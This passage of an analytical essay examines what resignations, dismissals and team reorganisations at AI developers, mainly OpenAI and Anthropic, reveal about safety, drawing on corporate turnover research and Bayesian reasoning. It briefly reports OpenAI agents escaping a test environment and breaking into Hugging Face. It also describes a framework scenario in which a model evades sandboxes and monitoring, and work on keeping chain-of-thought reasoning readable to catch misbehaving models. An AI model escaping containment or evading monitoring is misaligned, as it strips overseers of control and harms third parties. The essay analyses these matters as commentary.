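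Jenter and Lewellen's sample covers 2,727 departures at 2,977 large and medium-sized American companies between 1993 and 2011. Across all levels of performance, they attribute 38% of departures to poor results using one method, and 55% using a second that allows for some performance-related departures even at very successful companies. Earlier studies typically classified between 13% and 21% of departures as forced. Jenter and Lewellen judged that 41% of the departures classified as voluntary under Parrino's rules were probably due to poor performance.

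This is good evidence that chief executives lose their jobs over bad results more often than public announcements suggest, but weaker evidence of accountability. Jenter and Lewellen include people who simply gave up, and they measure performance by share price relative to the industry, which may have little to do with what the chief executive did. In *CEO Turnover and Relative Performance Evaluation*, Jenter and Kanaan studied 1,590 departures and found that boards dismiss chief executives for industry-wide trouble. When the part of performance that came from the industry fell from the 75th percentile to the 25th, the probability of a forced departure rose by about half. They found the same pattern in a larger sample with 875 forced departures. Some of these chief executives probably lost their jobs over events they could not control, although a downturn might also reveal which ones are weak.

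Jenter and Lewellen also looked at misconduct, including false accounts and the backdating of share options. They identified 412 chief executives who were in office when a period of misconduct ended. In the following years, 21% left each year, compared with 12% in other years. Part of the difference reflects the poor share performance that usually accompanied the scandal. After allowing for that, they estimated that misconduct raised the yearly chance of a performance-induced departure from about 6% to 16%.

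The researchers found no significant rise in departures after misconduct at companies whose share price had done extremely well, and concluded that boards seem willing to forgive misconduct if performance is high enough. Few companies combine a scandal with excellent returns, so the estimate for this group is less certain than the overall one. The result is still troubling for anyone who relies on boards to restrain a fast-growing company.

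### Scapegoats in companies and in baseball

Under the scapegoating hypothesis, power should affect who loses their job. Boeker's *Power and Managerial Dismissal* (1992) examined this among semiconductor companies. When results were poor, powerful chief executives tended to stay while the managers below them lost their jobs. Companies with weaker chief executives were more likely to replace the chief executive. This fits scapegoating well, but the data come from one industry, and chief executives might also gain power because they are better than their subordinates.

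Of the 264 companies in Srinivasan's study that had overstated profits, 191 changed their finance chief and 147 their chief executive, so at least 44 replaced the finance chief but kept the chief executive. Some of these finance chiefs may have taken the blame for pressure from above, and others may have falsified the accounts themselves. Counts of departures do not distinguish between these cases.

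Baseball is useful for studying turnover after failure because it has long records and clear results. Studies of North American teams commonly found that those that changed managers more often did worse. The dispute over why goes back to Grusky's *Managerial Succession and Organizational Effectiveness* (1963). In *Scapegoating in Baseball* (1964), Gamson and Scotch argued in reply that teams change managers because they are losing. In their view, the manager has little influence over results, and firing him is a ritual that shows disappointed supporters that the club has acted.

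Like a safety lead, a baseball manager answers for results that depend heavily on other people's decisions. According to Hill (2009), in *The Effect of Frequent Managerial Turnover on Organizational Performance*, the manager bears nearly all the responsibility for the team's results, but the players sign their contracts with the owner, and the manager cannot dismiss them on his own.

If the fired manager was to blame, the team should improve without him, and at first sight most teams do. *Should the Manager be Fired?*, from the Society for American Baseball Research, counts 118 teams that changed managers in mid-season between 1901 and 1975. Of these, 78 did better under the new manager and 39 did worse.

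Owners fire managers when teams are losing, and some losing is bad luck. Suppose a team is good enough to win half its games but happens to lose 30 of its first 50. If the owner fires the manager, the team will probably win about half of its remaining games, and the new manager will get credit for a recovery that would have happened anyway. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. It was the strongest pattern in *Managerial Succession and Team Effectiveness*, a study of Japanese professional baseball from 1950 to 1975. To detect any effect of firing a manager, researchers need to compare the team's later record with those of equally unlucky teams that kept their managers, or at least with the record the team should have been expected to have.

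Research with more data has not settled whether replacing a manager improves results. Hill studied 26 American teams over 25 seasons and found that changing the manager lowered performance, as did changing managers frequently. *Gambling with leadership succession in Brazilian football* covers 594 changes of head coach between 2003 and 2018. It found slight signs of improvement only after seven games and no clear benefit overall, and presents this as support for ritual scapegoating. By contrast, Paine, in *Maybe The New-Manager Bounce Is Real After All*, compared baseball teams' results under new managers with forecasts based on their earlier results. After the new manager's first month, the teams won 47.9% of their games against a forecast of 45.8%, or about two extra wins in every hundred games. This is an informal analysis in a newsletter, but it tries to account for how bad the teams already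 were.

Replacing the person in charge of a team seems to have a small effect, which could be positive or negative. This supports half of the scapegoating hypothesis, since it suggests that many dismissed managers had not caused the losses, but it doesn't show why the owners fired them. An owner may have sincerely believed that the manager was at fault, or may have replaced a poor manager with another poor one.

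A company that replaces directors to improve its image may also make real changes. Srinivasan notes that after the accounting fraud at the telecommunications company WorldCom, its new directors included a former US attorney general and a former chairman of the body that writes American accounting standards. Such appointments reassure investors, but they also give the board members who can understand the company's accounts.

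### Leaving before the bad news

A director who expects a scandal has good reasons to leave early, so that someone else holds her seat when the news breaks. If she stays, she faces damage to her reputation, fewer invitations to other boards, and months of additional meetings.

Srinivasan's data show little sign that outside directors left because they saw a restatement coming. In the three years before their restatements, companies that had overstated profits lost 13.5% of their outside directors, compared with 13.9% at companies with technical restatements, whose directors had no such reason to leave. But the typical misstatement lasted only about a year, so the three-year figure could hide a rise in departures in the last few months. Many outside directors may also have been unaware of any problem. In a survey of 250 non-executive directors that Srinivasan cites, respondents strongly doubted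 that they received timely and adequate information.

In *Do Independent Director Departures Predict Future Bad Events?* (2017), Fahlenbrach, Low and Stulz started with independent directors who left unexpectedly and followed the companies afterwards. Those companies later performed worse than others and were more likely to restate their earnings and face shareholder lawsuits. Losing a good director may have caused the trouble, so they also looked at companies whose directors had died, since a death removes a director without reflecting what she knew. The results fitted better with directors having seen the trouble coming. *More than solely reactive*, a later paper on financial misstatements, likewise treats some audit committee departures as anticipatory.

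The main weakness is that nobody observes what the directors knew. A higher risk across many companies is also weak evidence about a single resignation, because directors leave unexpectedly for many private reasons.

Safety leads could be more likely than outside directors to leave early, because they see the test results first and do not depend on management's summary of them. But they may also leave early just because a rival has offered them a better job.

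### What carries over to AI developers

None of these studies covers people whose job is to restrain a company from within. Chief compliance officers, risk officers and heads of computer security would be closer counterparts to safety leads than chief executives are, but they are harder to track. Srinivasan could take directors' names from the documents that listed companies send to shareholders before votes, and Jenter and Lewellen used a commercial database of top executives. Heads of compliance or security often appear in neither, so there may be no public record of their departure.

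There are too few AI developers to repeat the main tests. To have an 80% chance of detecting the gap Srinivasan found (48% of directors leaving versus 33%), a researcher would need roughly 165 directors in each group. With eight outside directors per board, that means more than 20 companies that had failed and as many that hadn't. The actual number needed is higher because directors on the same board often leave together.

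A private developer also lacks the public share price that Jenter and Lewellen use to measure performance. Investors value private companies when they put in new money, but too rarely to show how a company was doing in the months before someone left. Google's AI laboratory belongs to a listed company, but that company's share price mostly reflects its other businesses.

AI developers have nothing like a restatement, which is probably a bigger obstacle. A restatement has a date and an amount, and the company concedes that its earlier figures were wrong. That let Srinivasan rank failures by severity and check whether the worst ones led to audit committee members losing their seats. Some AI incidents become public, as several did in 2026, but there is no common standard for judging how serious they were or when the faulty decision was made. A model released with weak safeguards may also cause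 no visible harm for a long time, in which case researchers have no event from which to start tracking turnover.

Demand for AI researchers also weakens the penalty for losing a job. Desai and colleagues, cited by Srinivasan, found that 92% of managers who left after restatements failed to find comparable work. People who leave AI developers seem to do far better, as Lilian Weng's start-up and Dylan Scandinaro's move from Anthropic to OpenAI suggest. A good new job is therefore weak evidence of whether someone left in disgrace, and the fear of losing their jobs should influence these people's conduct less than it influences that of a company director with a reputation to protect.

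If boards overlook misconduct when the share price is soaring, as the finding about forgiveness suggests, directors of an AI developer whose revenue is multiplying may be equally reluctant to remove its chief executive after a safety failure. Jenter and Lewellen did not study such companies, so this is a prediction. Even as a prediction, it means that a chief executive keeping his job after an incident is weak evidence that he did nothing wrong.

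Srinivasan's comparison of directors within a single board requires neither a share price nor a large number of companies. After a serious incident at an AI developer, an outsider could check whether directors on the committee that oversees safety left more often than the other directors, and whether the executive who approved the release left or only the people who advised on it. With so few people, the result would be closer to a case history than a statistic, and the outsider would still need to find out who decided what.

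## Why safety staff leave, and what a departure proves

When a safety researcher quits an AI developer, commentators often treat the departure itself as evidence about the company. Their argument has three premises:

- Safety staff know more than outsiders about how the developer handles risk.
- Leaving costs them money and influence, so they do not do it lightly.
- A belief that the company neglects safety explains their leaving better than anything else does.

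If these premises are all true, the departure shows that safety is losing to other goals inside the company. But they are true of only some people who leave, so the argument is much stronger for some departures than for others.

### What safety staff know

Safety staff see things that outsiders don't. David Robinson, who resigned from OpenAI in autumn 2026, had helped draft its Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 major launches, according to the Indian Express article *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*. Anyone in that job would learn what the published reports left out.

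Safety staff can know the test results without knowing how executives reached a decision. Daniel Kokotajlo told Goldman that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, seemed to have been consolidating power since late 2023, but he admitted that he'd had no access to what went on behind the scenes.

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 drew far more attention than most, but his reasons depended less on inside knowledge. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, describes him as a pretraining researcher, so he worked on the first and largest stage of building a model, not on safety. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, calls him a whistleblower in her headline, but he told her he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, though he feared competition would push it to do so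 later.

A public report about another company was one of the things that alarmed Coxon. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published the report on the incident in August. Coxon described it as a shock, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, and he resigned days later.

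People with similar knowledge can also make opposite choices. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was right. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for controlling superintelligent systems. But he thought the company was trying its best, and he stayed. Coxon's departure therefore adds little to what both men had already said about the danger. But Goldman noted in 2024 that the leading AI researchers Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun considered such fears overblown.

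### What leaving costs

AI developers pay staff partly in equity, a stake in the company. Equity normally vests, or becomes the employee's own, after a set time in the job. Employees who leave give up any equity that hasn't vested and usually keep the rest.

Coxon gave up his Anthropic equity when he left. He told Mills that he had been there for four months and would have needed six for it to vest. He still owns equity in OpenAI, his previous employer, which competes with Anthropic and could benefit from criticism of it. But he accused both companies of acting irresponsibly, so his warning could also reduce the value of his OpenAI equity.

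Mills contrasts Coxon with researchers who resigned from Google over safety after years of work, presumably with their stock already vested. Like anyone who quits a well-paid job, they gave up future pay. Some developers also let staff sell vested shares to investors. A researcher who has sold several million dollars' worth can afford to resign on principle or to take a year off, so outsiders learn less from her departure than from Coxon's.

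An offer from a rival may remove the financial cost of leaving. Jan Leike joined Anthropic soon after leaving OpenAI in May 2024. Andrea Vallone, who had spent three years at OpenAI, later moved to Anthropic to work under him, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI safety researcher joins Anthropic's alignment team*. Outsiders can't tell whether either of them lost money by moving without knowing what each company paid them.

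It is harder to assess how much influence a person gives up by leaving. A researcher whose managers already ignore her gives up little, so a small sacrifice can itself be a sign that safety is losing out to other priorities. Others, such as Coxon and Robinson, reach more people by leaving than they would have from inside. Coxon's resignation post drew more than 125 million views, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*, and Robinson explained his decision in The Atlantic.

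### Other reasons to go

Burnout is probably common in these jobs, but few people announce it. Kokotajlo described the departures of 2024 as people "sort of individually giving up", which could mean that they were tired, that they thought nobody would listen, or both. Burnout can come from losing arguments about safety for two years, so it doesn't rule out a safety problem. It does make the cause of a departure hard to identify, perhaps even for the person who leaves.

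Some people leave because they disagree with their company about how to make AI safe. Robinson objected to what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, in which the company releases systems and strengthens the safeguards when problems appear. He wanted safeguards closer to those of nuclear power and aviation. In the essay, which Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* quotes, he also called for new science to be developed before companies build more capable models, to ensure that those models behave safely when nobody is watching.

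A company can take safety seriously and still favour iterative deployment, because real use exposes problems that tests miss. Robinson's departure shows that he had lost an argument about method, but whether safety suffered depends on who was right. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* reported that the company had recently cancelled the release of a model that often ignored instructions. That is evidence of restraint, but it doesn't fully answer Robinson, who was complaining about a culture in which people trust themselves to fix problems as they arise.

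Other people leave to do similar work elsewhere. Vallone had led OpenAI's research on how models should respond to users who show signs of emotional dependence or mental distress, and she joined a team at Anthropic that also studies risks from models. Dylan Scandinaro moved from Anthropic to OpenAI. A move like this doesn't by itself show that the old employer neglected safety more than the new one, because these two moves would then show that each company was worse than the other. A steady flow of staff from one company to the other would be better evidence.

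The Tom's Guide article *OpenAI’s head of ethics just quit* urged similar caution about the safety leaders who left OpenAI in the summer of 2026. Without evidence connecting their decisions, it would be unfair to assume they shared a disagreement with the company.

### Exit, voice and loyalty

*Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), by the economist Albert Hirschman, is the best-known account of this kind of choice. When an organisation gets worse, its members or customers can leave, which he calls exit, or stay and try to change it, which he calls voice. Loyalty makes them slower to leave and more likely to complain. The possibility of exit can also strengthen voice, because managers have more reason to listen to someone who might quit.

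A company that loses customers learns that something is wrong, but it needs complaints to find out what. Outsiders watching an AI developer have the same problem when a researcher leaves without explaining why.

Exit can also weaken voice, because the people who care most about quality are often the first to leave and would have complained most effectively. Hirschman's example was the Nigerian railway, whose service stayed poor after its most demanding customers switched to lorries. An AI developer that loses its most worried researchers could similarly have less disagreement in its meetings. Kokotajlo warned of groupthink among those who remained at OpenAI, because the majority's opinions and the staff's incentives influence which views seem reasonable. A later fall in resignations might then mean only that the likely critics had already left.

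Hirschman also explained why people might stay as things get worse. Unlike a customer who stops buying a bad toaster, a researcher who quits an AI developer still has to live with whatever it builds, so she may stay because she fears it would behave even worse without her. Hirschman was suspicious of this reasoning. Some American officials who privately opposed the Vietnam War could tell themselves that staying was a public service, while the government treated them as its official dissenters and discounted their predictable objections. Members of a safety team that nobody leaves may likewise believe they are helping while the developer discounts their objections.

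In September 2026, many staff at AI developers raised concerns without resigning. Jasmine Wang, then a safety researcher at OpenAI, wrote that she and 1,385 others had signed a petition asking the US government to pace AI development. She guessed that this was 8–10% of the staff of the leading developers, according to thezvi. The petition is better evidence of how widespread the worry is than public resignations over safety, because far more people have signed than resigned. But signing is a smaller sacrifice than quitting, and outsiders can learn little from it about any particular developer.

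### How much a departure should change a reader's mind

Bayes' rule is a way to work out how far new evidence should change a belief:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if a claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false.

All the numbers in this example are invented. A reader thinks there is a 30% chance that a developer's leaders have repeatedly overridden sound safety warnings during the past year, which is odds of 3 to 7, or about 0.43. She thinks a particular safety lead has a 40% chance of leaving within the year if this is true, and still a 25% chance if it is false, because people in this industry change jobs often. The likelihood ratio is 40 ÷ 25 = 1.6. When the safety lead leaves, the reader multiplies her odds by 1.6, which raises them to 0.69 and the probability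 to 41%.

Then four of her colleagues leave too. If all five had decided independently, the reader could multiply the odds by 1.6 five times, which would raise the probability to 82%. But the four may have followed her because they trusted her judgement about the company, liked working for her, or were offered jobs as a team by her new employer. Suppose the chance that all four would follow her was 50% if the claim is true and 40% if it is false. Their departures then multiply the odds by only 1.25. Together, the five departures multiply the odds by 1.6 × 1.25 = 2, which raises the probability to 46%.

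The people who stay are also evidence, though news reports about departures rarely mention them. Suppose the five who left were half of a team of ten, and everyone decided independently. Each person had a 60% chance of staying if the claim is true and a 75% chance if it is false, so each one who stayed multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 0.8. Including the five who stayed lowers the probability of the claim from 82% to 60%.

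A person's statement on leaving can matter more than the departure itself. Suppose a departing safety lead would publicly describe a specific overridden warning 20% of the time if the claim is true, and 2% of the time if it is false, through error or exaggeration. Her statement would have a likelihood ratio of 10 and, together with her departure, would raise the reader's estimate from 30% to 87%.

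The departures at OpenAI in spring 2024 were closely connected. *OpenAI's leadership shakeup continues* (Hetzner, 2024) lists Ilya Sutskever, Leike, Kokotajlo, William Saunders and Leopold Aschenbrenner. Sutskever and Leike jointly led the Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems far more capable than people, and Aschenbrenner was a member. Sutskever had also helped the board remove Altman in November 2023, but Altman returned within days. That gave Sutskever a reason to leave whatever he thought of OpenAI's safety work. Aschenbrenner didn't choose to leave, because OpenAI fired him. Treating these departures as five independent judgements on OpenAI would greatly overstate the evidence.

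### What people said when they resigned

Leike and Kokotajlo criticised their employer directly. Leike wrote that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). He also said his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. OpenAI had promised the team 20% of the company's existing computing resources, so that complaint could be checked against records of what the team received. Altman agreed that OpenAI had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it.

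Kokotajlo told Goldman that staff who tried to publish research on the risks of AGI faced a "chilling effect", and that OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over what they could publish. The removal of three safety-minded directors after Altman's return was decisive for him. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial, but it didn't address his claim about publication.

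Others mainly criticized the industry. Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on its readiness for AGI, left in October 2024 to do policy research with fewer limits on what he could publish. He said that neither OpenAI nor any other leading developer was ready for AGI, but he did not present this as a failing particular to OpenAI. OpenAI said it supported his decision to leave. Steven Adler, another safety researcher who left OpenAI, called the race to build AGI a very risky gamble (Fortune, 2025). Coxon also mainly criticized the industry, although he named both OpenAI and Anthropic. Around that time, Anthropic said it was taking steps to put safety ahead of speed when the two conflict.

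Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, resigned from Google in 2023 to warn about AI and, by his own account, not to criticize the company. He said he wanted to discuss AI's dangers without considering how his words affected Google, and that Google had acted very responsibly.

Some statements are too vague to classify. Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, left in February 2026 with a letter warning that "the world is in peril". He wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, but gave no specific reason for leaving, according to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic*. He may have had a serious complaint about Anthropic, but readers can't tell what it was or check it.

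When Sutskever left OpenAI, he publicly called its progress miraculous and said he was confident that it would build safe and beneficial AGI. He said he was leaving for a personally meaningful project, which turned out to be Safe Superintelligence, an AI company he co-founded the following month. This is consistent with him leaving for a better opportunity, but also with him having lost confidence in OpenAI and preferring not to discuss it.

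### Why silence before May 2024 means little

Sutskever made his statement on 14 May 2024. Days later, the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI had required departing employees to sign lifetime non-disparagement agreements or lose their vested equity, which for many was most of what they had earned at the company. The agreements, which OpenAI had used since at least 2019, also barred employees from disclosing the terms. They became public because Kokotajlo refused to sign and shared the details.

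The agreements biased the public record in OpenAI's favour. A former employee who thought the company reckless and one who had no complaints would both say nothing, and outsiders, who didn't know about the agreements, could easily take the silence for contentment. Those who did speak also looked unusual, since few others were saying the same thing.

In the invented example, a departing safety lead was ten times as likely to describe an overridden warning if the leaders had overridden warnings. If she is free to speak and says nothing, the reader should lower the estimated probability that they did from 41% to about 36%. If an agreement makes such statements ten times rarer, whether or not the leaders overrode warnings, her silence lowers the estimate only to 40%.

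Altman said he was embarrassed by the terms and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. Later in May, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity and released most of them from the non-disparagement terms, except where the terms bound both sides. The threat may still have discouraged criticism while it lasted, because former employees couldn't know that OpenAI would never take their equity.

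The change did not remove every financial pressure. gwern, a pseudonymous writer critical of OpenAI, claimed that as of July 2025 the company could still forbid former staff to sell their vested equity. Shares in a private company are of little use to someone who can't sell them, so this power could discourage criticism even if OpenAI never used it. Confidentiality duties also remained. Former staff can now say more freely that OpenAI is careless, but they may still be unable to publish test results or emails that would prove it.

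### The researchers OpenAI dismissed

The argument from departures doesn't apply to dismissals, because a dismissed researcher did not choose to make a sacrifice. A dismissal can still be evidence of what an employer won't tolerate, although the two sides usually disagree about what the researcher was dismissed for.

In April 2024 OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner and another researcher, Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. Aschenbrenner said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. He claims that the leak allegation was a pretext and that OpenAI fired him for taking concerns about its security to the board. OpenAI denied that those concerns led to his dismissal.

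On 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. All three had worked on keeping a model's chain of thought, the written reasoning that many models produce before they answer, readable by people. Researchers use it to catch models that misbehave. That summer Ryan Greenblatt, then at the safety nonprofit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid designs that would hide this reasoning. Balesni wrote a similar proposal inside OpenAI. He says that he discussed it with a board member, that OpenAI authorised him to talk to Greenblatt, and that he gave Greenblatt a version without company secrets. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, on which Greenblatt also worked.

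On 1 September the news site The Information claimed that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI started looking for the source of the leak. According to Hindustan Times, investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones. The investigators found that some of the researchers had set their Signal messages to him to disappear. About a week later, OpenAI fired all three.

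OpenAI said that the researchers had broken clear policies on sensitive information and that it had not fired them for raising safety concerns. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces a 9 October statement in which OpenAI's research leaders said the investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the researchers had described. The company later spoke of a "pattern of misconduct" but did not publish details, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*.

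The researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside OpenAI, and Greenblatt denies leaking any to The Information. Korbak wrote that OpenAI gave him only a spoken explanation, about how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes him as believing that he was really fired for warning about losing the ability to monitor AI agents. Balesni said OpenAI told him that he had talked too much to outside safety organisations. Wang said the company accused her of repeatedly opening an executive's email. She said she had asked OpenAI to remove her access nearly a year earlier, and that she had opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it. A spokeswoman later said OpenAI had no problem with the access itself.

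OpenAI's secrecy has a plausible innocent explanation. Describing the information could disclose it, and employers have legal reasons not to discuss individual cases. Anthropic also treats model designs as unusually sensitive, and excluded them when it agreed in October to give METR staff access similar to that of its own employees. Disappearing messages make it harder for a company to establish what its staff shared, and deprive innocent staff of a way to clear themselves, though Korbak called the practice basic security in Silicon Valley.

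The researchers did not lose their jobs as soon as they criticized OpenAI publicly. On 11 September Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and very happy that he was allowed to say so, and he kept his job for almost three more weeks. This is some evidence against the theory that OpenAI simply punishes critics, but managers may still have treated a minor breach more harshly because critics had committed it. Balesni said that part of him hoped the explanation was just a badly run investigation, mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep after a difficult summer.

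The similarity to Aschenbrenner's case makes the researchers' account somewhat more believable. In both cases OpenAI alleged leaks and dismissed people who had worked with outside researchers, and at least one of them had raised concerns with a board member. But very strict secrecy rules would also lead to such dismissals, especially of safety researchers, whose work often requires them to talk to outsiders.

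Whatever the motive, the dismissals could discourage other staff from speaking. Korbak said former colleagues had told him they were afraid to talk to outside organisations or raise safety concerns. In a letter to OpenAI's board and safety committees, the three asked the company to keep its promise to embed outside auditors, preserve its ability to monitor models, and support open discussion with outside researchers. They also asked for clear rules on how employees may work with outside organisations. The company said it strongly agreed with their recommendations, and on 22 October it announced that it had run a trial with embedded researchers from METR and Redwood. METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings it could share.

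An independent reviewer could examine the evidence without publishing OpenAI's secrets. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the researchers addressed their letter to the company's oversight groups, and the board has the authority to order such a review. OpenAI's public replies to the researchers have come from research leaders and spokespeople, who work for the management that dismissed them.

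## When a safety team is dissolved or merged

A developer can change its oversight without dismissing anyone or losing anyone to a rival. It can break up a safety team, combine it with another, or give it a new boss. The news usually reports such a reorganisation as the end of a team, but the fate of the team's name says little about oversight. Four other things matter more:

- Staff: how many people do the work, and whether it is still their main job.
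- Budget and computing power: research on large models needs the same scarce chips as product development.
- Reporting line: who sets the team's priorities, judges its members' performance and hears their bad news first.
- Decision rights: who holds them after the change, and over what.

The size of a safety team and safety staff's right to stop a release can change separately. Suppose a developer splits its 30-person safety team across six product groups but still requires the head of safety to sign off every release. She can still stop a release, although she may now find it harder to learn what she is signing. Suppose another developer doubles its safety team to 60 people and, at the same time, transfers the final signature to the head of product. The larger headcount and budget suggest that safety has gained influence, but nobody on the team can stop a release any more.

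### OpenAI's teams from Superalignment to the 2026 merger

OpenAI's Superalignment team, announced in July 2023, had two advantages that most safety teams lack. One of its leaders, Ilya Sutskever, was the company's chief scientist, and OpenAI had publicly promised the team 20% of its computing power. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, after Sutskever and his co-leader, Jan Leike, resigned. The move renewed allegations of rifts over safety, according to The National's *Former OpenAI executive says safety has taken a backseat* (2024). The company said it would spread the team's work across its research groups.

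The promise of computing power was smaller than it sounded. OpenAI had pledged Superalignment 20% of what it had secured by July 2023, to be used over four years. If OpenAI's total supply had grown fivefold in that time, the pledge would have come to 4% of the new total. Obsolete cites a Fortune investigation which found that OpenAI never delivered the promised computing power. If that is right, Superalignment lacked the resources it was promised before it was dissolved in May 2024, and the date of its dissolution doesn't reliably show when safety research weakened.

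OpenAI broke up a second team, AGI Readiness, when its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned in October 2024. The team had advised the company on how prepared OpenAI and the rest of the world were for AGI. Its members moved to other teams. Splitting up a team probably harms this kind of work more than it harms technical research, because a researcher can continue an experiment under a new manager, but advice meant for the whole company needs someone senior enough to deliver it.

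Mission Alignment, which OpenAI disbanded in February 2026 after 16 months, is a weaker example. The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* calls it Superalignment's successor, but the two teams did different work. Mission Alignment helped employees and the public understand the company's mission, and its staff moved to other jobs at OpenAI. Counting it as another dissolved safety team makes the pattern look more regular than it was.

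The largest change came in July 2026. Wired's Zeff reported that Saachi Jain and the rest of OpenAI's safety staff would report to Mia Glaese. Glaese had been a vice president of research and head of alignment, and became vice president of research and safety. She reports to Mark Chen, the chief research officer, according to aidatumpoint's *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss Who Does Not Report to Safety*. A warning from Jain's staff therefore goes through two executives who are also responsible for research before it reaches the chief executive, unless someone goes around them.

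How much independence the safety organisation lost in the merger depends on how separate it was from research before. The Next Web counted the merger as the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research leader. If that count is right, safety had already lost some of its separation from research, and July's change was smaller than the headlines implied.

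### What happened to Preparedness

The Preparedness team is the hardest case because OpenAI denies closing it. The first version of the company's framework for catastrophic risks, from December 2023, set up both this team and the Safety Advisory Group, according to *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents. *OpenAI Revamps Safety Protocol* reported at the time that the team evaluated the models and the advisory group reviewed its work.

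*OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. According to the report, senior staff in existing teams took over the work, with separate people responsible for biological and cyber risks, and nobody appeared to have lost a job. OpenAI reportedly described the change as "streamlining", a word also quoted in *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* (Dent, 2026).

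In a denial printed in ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026), OpenAI pointed to the research leaders for each kind of risk who report to Jain. Constantin added the denial to her article, admitted she should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing, and noted that the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report.

In both accounts, the work continues, and different senior people lead it for different kinds of risk. The accounts differ on whether those people and their staff still form a team. Both could be accurate, because "team" can mean different things. OpenAI may mean several specialists with the same boss, while the newspaper's sources may mean a unit with its own head, budget and meetings. A current list of members and the name of whoever leads them would largely settle the question.

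The distinction matters because some dangers are visible only to someone who looks across subjects, and Constantin concluded that no single team now had the whole picture. In an example from OpenAI's framework, a model that is good at hacking and can carry out long tasks without direction might get past the company's sandboxes (closed test environments) and monitoring. OpenAI could then lose its ability to track every other risk. A specialist in one field could miss this danger because it comes from the combination of abilities. On OpenAI's account, Jain is the obvious person to connect the findings, but she also runs the rest of safety systems.

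The assessments continued after the reported closure. About a week later, on 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that its new model, Astra, had reached the framework's highest threshold for cyber capabilities. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that it had. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), a safety report from 17 November, still contains a preparedness assessment that covers all three kinds of risk. This is good evidence that the function survived, but much weaker evidence about its quality, since a section with the same heading could rest on more or less work than before.

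The table compares the five changes.

| Change at OpenAI | Staff | Budget and computing power | Reporting line | Decision rights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment dissolved, May 2024 | Both leaders left, work spread across research | Pledge ended, reportedly never met | Into the wider research organisation | None known to lose |
| AGI Readiness dissolved, October 2024 | Leader left, others moved | Unknown | Several managers | Advice only |
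| Mission Alignment dissolved, February 2026 | All seven moved | Unknown | Several managers | None known to lose |
| Safety merged with research, July 2026 | Head of safety systems left, teams remained | Unknown | To Glaese, then Mark Chen | Unchanged on paper |
| Preparedness split up, July 2026 (disputed) | No known job losses | Unknown | Subject leaders report to Jain | Unchanged on paper |

The budget column is mostly blank because OpenAI rarely says what its safety teams receive. One figure emerged in August 2026, when *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) put the overhead of the company's new monitoring at about 20% in computing power. The Superalignment pledge was for the same percentage, but it was meant for research on future systems, while the monitoring covers current ones. A developer can therefore devote a lot of computing power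 to safety while it closes safety teams, and an outsider who counts only teams would miss this.

### The Safety Advisory Group recommends and the chief executive decides

The last column hardly changes because, as far as is publicly known, none of these teams could stop a release. Even the Safety Advisory Group only makes recommendations, and management makes the final decision, as The Decoder noted when OpenAI published the second version of the framework in April 2025. The 2023 version worked similarly.

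The group considers two kinds of report before a release. A Capabilities Report covers what the model can do. If the model has crossed a danger threshold, a Safeguards Report lists the ways it could cause severe harm, how well each safeguard works and how much risk remains. The group can then do one of three things:

1. Recommend release because the safeguards reduce the risk enough.
2. Ask for more tests of the safeguards.
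3. Find the safeguards inadequate and propose stronger ones or a more limited release.

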